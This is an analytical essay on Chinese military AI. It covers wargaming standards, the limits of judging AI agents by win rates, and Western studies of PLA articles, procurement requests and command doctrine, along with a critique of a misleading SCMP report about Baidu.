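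Language models need extra steps because they work with text. The system gives the model a written description of the situation and a simplified picture of the map. The model replies in ordinary language, and a parser turns the reply into the same kind of action list that other agents produce. Because these models can be slow, the system can keep running without waiting for an answer.

The parser is a weak point. If the model writes "move the tanks behind the hill", the parser must identify which tanks and which hill. The simulation will reject a move that breaks the rules, but it cannot detect a legal move that results from the parser misreading the instruction. The standard specifies the format of the parser's output but includes no test of its accuracy.

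The standard lists defence education, emergency rescue drills and business games as its uses. Nothing in the three-layer design is specifically military, and a flood exercise could use the same turn cycle. But the sample software is for land warfare, and the sample actions include indirect fire, electronic jamming and laying mines. The design seems to have been built around battles, so the civilian scope is best read as a claim about where it could be useful.

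A companion standard from the same day, *Wargaming terminology* (2025), has closer military connections. The PLA's Army Arms University proposed it and led the work, and three of the other five participating organisations also belong to the PLA. The standard defines wargames for diplomacy, markets, sport and entertainment as well as for training commanders.

It is not clear how much influence either document will have. The PLA held its first large-scale wargaming trials in 2025, and 20 units and academies showed their work at a meeting in Henan. China Central Television's *从手工到智能 我军兵棋系统迈向“人机协同”新阶段* (2025) describes dozens of systems, each made for a particular kind of battle under "common standards". The broadcaster does not name those standards, so they may be unrelated to the Institute's. The drafting of T/CICC 31006 was also a little careless. Its definition of a "wargame training environment"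 concerns terminals on a hardware data bus and appears to belong to some other document.

### Winning games and skill at command

In 2020 Hu Xiaofeng and Qi Dawei asked in the Institute's *Journal of Command and Control* how far it is from playing games to commanding operations. Hu, a major general, had led the development of wargames at the National Defense University. In an earlier review, which Yin and colleagues summarise, Hu and others reduced the difficulty to understanding the battlefield situation and deciding correctly what to do next.

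Games mostly test how well a player chooses moves. Under the Institute's standard, the agent receives the situation as an orderly set of data. The data may leave out some enemy forces, but the standard does not provide for false, late or contradictory reports. In a real war, a headquarters has to work out the situation for itself, and a commander who is good at choosing moves may still fail because the map shows a bridge that has since collapsed. China Brief made a similar point about the early agents, saying that their designers would find real combat far more complex than any of these games.

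Win rates are also a doubtful measure of skill within the game. Suppose that agent A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. If each plays the others equally often, all three win half their games. Now add D, a close copy of B. A beats both B and D, so it wins two-thirds of its games, while C loses to both and wins only one-third. A's win rate is now twice C's, although neither agent has changed and C still beats A every time. Yin and colleagues consider this a serious problem for wargames and say that Elo ratings, the system used in chess, do not handle it well.

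Expert ratings are one alternative to win rates, and they give more information about how an agent plays. In a test competition, players and specialists rated AlphaWar and the top-ranked human on their use of weapons, use of terrain, coordination, strategy and speed of reaction. But Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet matched such scales to the abilities a commander needs, and they want specialists in command to help. A more demanding test would use scenarios new to the agent, some false reports, and a score that included casualties.

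A common reply is that an agent only needs to help a commander, not be one. Wu Keyu of the National University of Defense Technology told China Central Television that planning and decisions in war must include people. Wu wants people to solve complex problems with a machine's help while keeping their own insight and foresight. On this view, an agent that plays well in a limited game could still be useful, for instance by suggesting plans a staff had not considered.

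This lowers the standard an agent has to meet, but there still has to be evidence that the agent meets it. When a person and an agent win together, the result does not show whether the agent helped. Finding out would require the same teams to play comparable scenarios with and without it, and the published account of the 2025 human-machine event reports no such comparison. It would also matter whether the players ever overruled the agent and were right to do so. A team could win in Suzhou or Changsha without using much judgement of its own if it accepted the agent's plans as readily as players did in the American mosaic warfare games.

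## What Western analysts infer about the Chinese military and AI

Analysts outside China have three main kinds of public evidence about the PLA and AI: articles by Chinese specialists, wargaming contests, and PLA notices inviting companies to bid for work. The articles mostly discuss what AI might do, the contests show what programs can do in a game, and the notices show what military units wanted to buy. The Institute has contributed to the articles and the contests, but little of the research discussed here relies on its material.

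### Articles by Chinese specialists

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has produced two studies of Chinese journal articles. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), by Ryan Fedasiuk of CSET, examines 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. Fedasiuk thought that official plans were a poor guide to how AI was developing in practice, and that the people working on it might be more informative.

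These specialists expected AI to make it easier to find and hit targets, mainly through drones, smarter munitions and intelligence software. They also feared it would make miscalculation and escalation more likely. Engineers struggled to get enough data and computing power, and many service members lacked the technical knowledge to use AI. The study's summary does not name the journals, so it does not show what share of the articles the Institute published. The articles all predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

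For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the database the Institute used for its 2016 review, for articles from 2020 to 2022. The search paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". Bresnick read all 130 relevant articles and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. PLA staff wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The other 11 were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

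Many of the complaints were about data. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has not fought a war for over four decades, so it has little combat data, and its exercises are less intense than combat. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy might be using decoys. Other authors worried that technical standards were poor, that links to drones were fragile, and that an autonomous weapon could not be tested in every situation it could meet.

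Only one of the 59 articles came from the Institute's *Journal of Command and Control*, compared with nine from *National Defense Technology*. Part of the reason may be that the search terms did not include "command", so the search would have missed a paper on decision aids for a headquarters unless its title or abstract also mentioned something like weapons or deterrence. Chen Chi-Lian and others published the one article, on military data links, in 2020, and Bresnick uses it mainly for their views on making networks harder to disrupt. He cites none of the Institute's events.

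Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so they can show which problems specialists worry about, but not how worried the field is as a whole. Bresnick also treated some recommendations as signs of current weakness, reasoning that openly criticising the PLA could harm an author's career. This is reasonable, but academics everywhere call for more research, so some of these recommendations may be routine.

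Most of the Chinese authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI. This is weak evidence that it was, because Fedasiuk had found that Chinese specialists tended to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes because they cited outdated or inaccurate projections. Some also have a financial reason to stress the gap. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li of CETC as writing that China "urgently needs to catch up". CETC is a state defence electronics group and would probably receive some of the funding for that effort.

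In a more recent review from the American research organisation RAND, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. The main theme was the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The review covers 16 journals, but not the Institute's.

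Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, a risk that had worried many of the authors in both CSET studies. Chinese specialists may have lost interest in the subject, but the choice of articles could also explain the difference. Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would turn up articles about escalation, whereas most of RAND's 16 journals are technical.

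RAND's researchers also compared the articles with news of what the PLA was doing. They found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI for faster battlefield decisions or for groups of machines that work together, which are much closer to the Institute's interests.

### Contests as a way of designing war

Elsa Kania, who described the early human-machine contests in China Brief in 2019, thought they had uses beyond training. Some Chinese strategists speak of "designing" future war, which means working out new ways of fighting and building forces for them before an opponent does. The PLA last fought a war in 1979, and wargames let it try out ideas without fighting another. They also generate data for training better agents. Kania thought the PLA was doing this on a larger scale than the United States.

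If an AI agent kept beating human teams by sending cheap drones ahead to draw fire, officers could test the tactic in a field exercise and, if it worked, write it into a manual. That would be designing war in Kania's sense. But the article gives only the contests' scores and no example of a tactic that the PLA took from them. Kania was also cautious, and asked whether the PLA might overestimate how well the lessons of a game apply to real war.

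Kania (2025) goes further in *Command Confrontation*, writing that AI systems tested in wargames have "progressively transitioned to operational employment". Kania's example is War Skull, from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, though Kania qualifies it with "reportedly". The source is the university's own 2020 article about War Skull II winning on a "game field", and this is weak evidence that any unit uses the system.

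The same paper cites a 2024 article from the Institute's journal on how several AI agents built on language models could share the work of command. The article's authors all worked at PLA institutions, so the journal publishes military research on the subject, although this is one article among dozens of sources.

In *China's military-civil fusion aids the growth of wargames*, written for the defence publisher Janes in about 2021, Cociani links the national competitions to military-civil fusion and defence education. Cociani also describes wargames as a way to educate officers, test AI and recruit young graduates into the PLA and related institutions. The organisers' 2023 notice partly supports this, since it lists selecting people for defence work as an aim. To show that the competitions succeed at recruitment, an analyst would need to know how many players later joined and whether they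 would have joined anyway.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Each request describes something the PLA wants and invites companies to bid for the work. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the requests, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese originals.

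Many of the PLA's requests were for decision aids. One was for software to sort events by time and place and predict how they would develop. Another was for a system to automatically match intelligence from several sources by target location, and a third was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The PLA also wanted tools to detect American ships and submarines, recognise people by their faces or the way they walk, and make and detect deepfakes.

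A purchase request is better evidence of what the PLA wants than a journal article, because someone in a military organisation was prepared to pay. But it does not show that a company delivered the product or that the product worked. Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They had no access to classified purchases. They also do not cite individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the quotations.

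Contract awards would be stronger evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier, though they still don't show that the product reached a unit. CSET's *In The News* page describes a separate study of 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years.

The three kinds of evidence overlap most on decision aids:

| Subject | Articles | Contests | Purchase requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision aids | Hopes for faster decisions, doubts about trust | Agents play against people or advise them | Tools for commanders from the strategic to the tactical level |
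| Data | Scarce, sometimes on paper, hard to share | The game supplies it in good order | Software to collect and combine it |
| Groups of unmanned vehicles | Mostly concepts | Algorithms direct simulated aircraft | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once |
| Surveillance and deepfakes | A sizeable literature on influencing opinion | Not among the events described earlier | Face and gait recognition, deepfake tools |

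Between 2020 and 2022, specialists complained that PLA systems could not share or combine their data, and in the next two years the PLA requested software to do this. The specialists therefore seem to have described a problem that the PLA also recognised. Their articles did not necessarily lead to the requests, since a unit that kept its records on paper would already have known about the problem.

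The requests also suggest that the PLA has gone somewhat beyond the purely conceptual discussion that RAND found, at least to seeking prototypes. They are less useful for judging the Institute's wargames, because Probasco and colleagues largely left out requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and training, which they plan to cover separately. The PLA may well be buying wargaming agents that this study would have missed.

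### Whether the PLA expects too much of AI

Some Chinese military writing about AI is extravagant. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) quote one author who expected *Star Wars* to "become a reality". Some American experts have concluded that Chinese theorists overrate AI and overlook its weaknesses.

Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, tested this view in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, published in a journal of the US National Defense University Press. Takagi reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI, and 40 discussed using AI in decisions.

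The newspaper's contributors listed many dangers, including that unmanned weapons might escape control and that machines might act faster than political leaders could respond. Some wrote that reconnaissance produces masses of unlabelled data, that enemies will plant false information in it, and that ChatGPT gives more or less random answers on military matters outside its training data. Takagi concluded that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits. The comments on ChatGPT concern 2023 models, which were far weaker than today's, but enemy deception would be a problem for better models too.

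Takagi also explains why the PLA is pressing ahead. Many contributors believed that AI would change the form of war so much that some of the old problems would no longer matter. The study compares these to the manure from London's horses, which was a serious problem until cars replaced the horses. The comparison doesn't fit the shortage of data very well, because AI needs reliable data to work at all.

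The study is good evidence that Chinese officers can discuss AI's faults in public, including in the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. It is weaker evidence of the PLA's judgement as an institution, because different people wrote the hopeful and the cautious articles, and the officers who decide what to buy may agree with only one group. Takagi also states that the 2017 Party congress did not mention intelligentization, but Xi called for it in his report to the congress. This background error does not affect the count of articles.

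### Central control and junior commanders

RAND's *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?* (2025) examines whether the PLA might move from its traditional centralised command towards mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and some broad limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. For example, a captain ordered to hold a bridge until noon could move the company to better ground without the permission that centralised command would require.

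Chinese leaders have complained since 2015 about the "five incapables", which Kania lists as some commanders' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops and deal with the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weak officers. They also point out that these aids can centralise command. Software that gives a captain a clear map and three possible plans could also send the map to a distant general, who could then choose the plan.

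Using AI to make up for weak officers is also difficult because an officer who cannot judge a situation will have trouble noticing when the software's assessment is wrong. Some of the Chinese authors Bresnick studied worried about this kind of overreliance.

China's political system favours central control of the military. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) says that political commissars share command with regular officers at every level, which lets the Party monitor the armed forces. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, argues that Xi's concentration of power and insistence on Party discipline conflict with mission command. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) describes the same conflict within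 China, where some PLA researchers favour mission command because of the demands of future war.

Other analysts think the PLA can combine central control with decentralised command. Kania writes that its regional commands seem to be training for central control of strategy and large joint operations, but more initiative for commanders in the field. *China's Command Revolution* similarly describes a system that, within limits, can be centrally controlled and still allow more decentralised fighting. This seems plausible, because Beijing could decide for itself whether to fire on an American ship and still let a captain choose where to cross a river.

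How far the PLA adopts mission command matters to China's opponents because American forces have traditionally tried to disrupt an enemy's command and control. This would achieve less against units that could carry on without orders, and Military Times reports that RAND's researchers regard full adoption of mission command as the most dangerous option for the United States and its allies. The purchase requests do not show whether the PLA is moving in that direction. The published description of a system for controlling 80 aircraft does not specify whether it would serve a general at headquarters or a major near the front. A better indication would be what the software lets a junior officer do once the link to headquarters fails.

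### Plans, careers and the Baidu story

An article on military AI may describe something the PLA has decided to do or something the author wants it to do, or it may mainly help the author's career. Bassler and Noon call the writings they studied "not authoritative", Bresnick does not claim that the authors have influence, and Wang and colleagues warn that journals may not represent PLA practice. A purchase or exercise that matches what an article describes would be better evidence of a plan.

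On 12 January 2024 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that a PLA laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its own AI and two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. The story was based on a December 2023 paper in *Command Control and Simulation* by Sun Yifeng, Wu Jiang and colleagues at a PLA information engineering university, but it went well beyond what the paper could support. Baidu's shares fell by 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day, which took about HK$36 billion off the company's value.

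Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* compared the story with the paper. Sun and colleagues proposed a program that would predict how a battle might develop, but they had not built it. Their "experiments" consisted of three questions to chatbots:

- They gave Ernie a list of the forces in the American strikes on Libya in 1986 and asked how the Americans would attack.
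- They then asked Ernie how Libya should respond.
- They gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where the units on it would go next.

Sun and colleagues found Ernie's answers too general. Both conflicts are also well documented, so the models may have been recalling what happened instead of predicting it.

The newspaper withdrew the claim of a physical link but still reported that the laboratory had tested "its AI system" on the commercial models. It did not flag the change until the evening after the shares had fallen. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, argues persuasively that there was neither a link nor a working military system. But the authors worked for the PLA, so the paper is evidence that some military researchers were trying out commercial chatbots in 2023, though not that Baidu was helping them.

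The paper was also not the Institute's work. It appeared in *Command Control and Simulation*, which belongs to the 716th Research Institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a state-owned builder of warships and civilian vessels. But some authors have written for both that journal and the Institute's. Members of the team that wrote the paper had published another on agents for land battles in the Institute's journal in 2022, and presented one on AI models for wargames at an Institute forum in 2023.

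The shipbuilder's journal was also the source of widely reported stories in 2024 and 2026 about a Chinese "AI commander". The phrase was already in use in 2018, when the makers of Xiao Yi called it an "AI commander program" and Kania used the same label for Prophet 1.0. Both programs played wargames, and neither had commanded troops.
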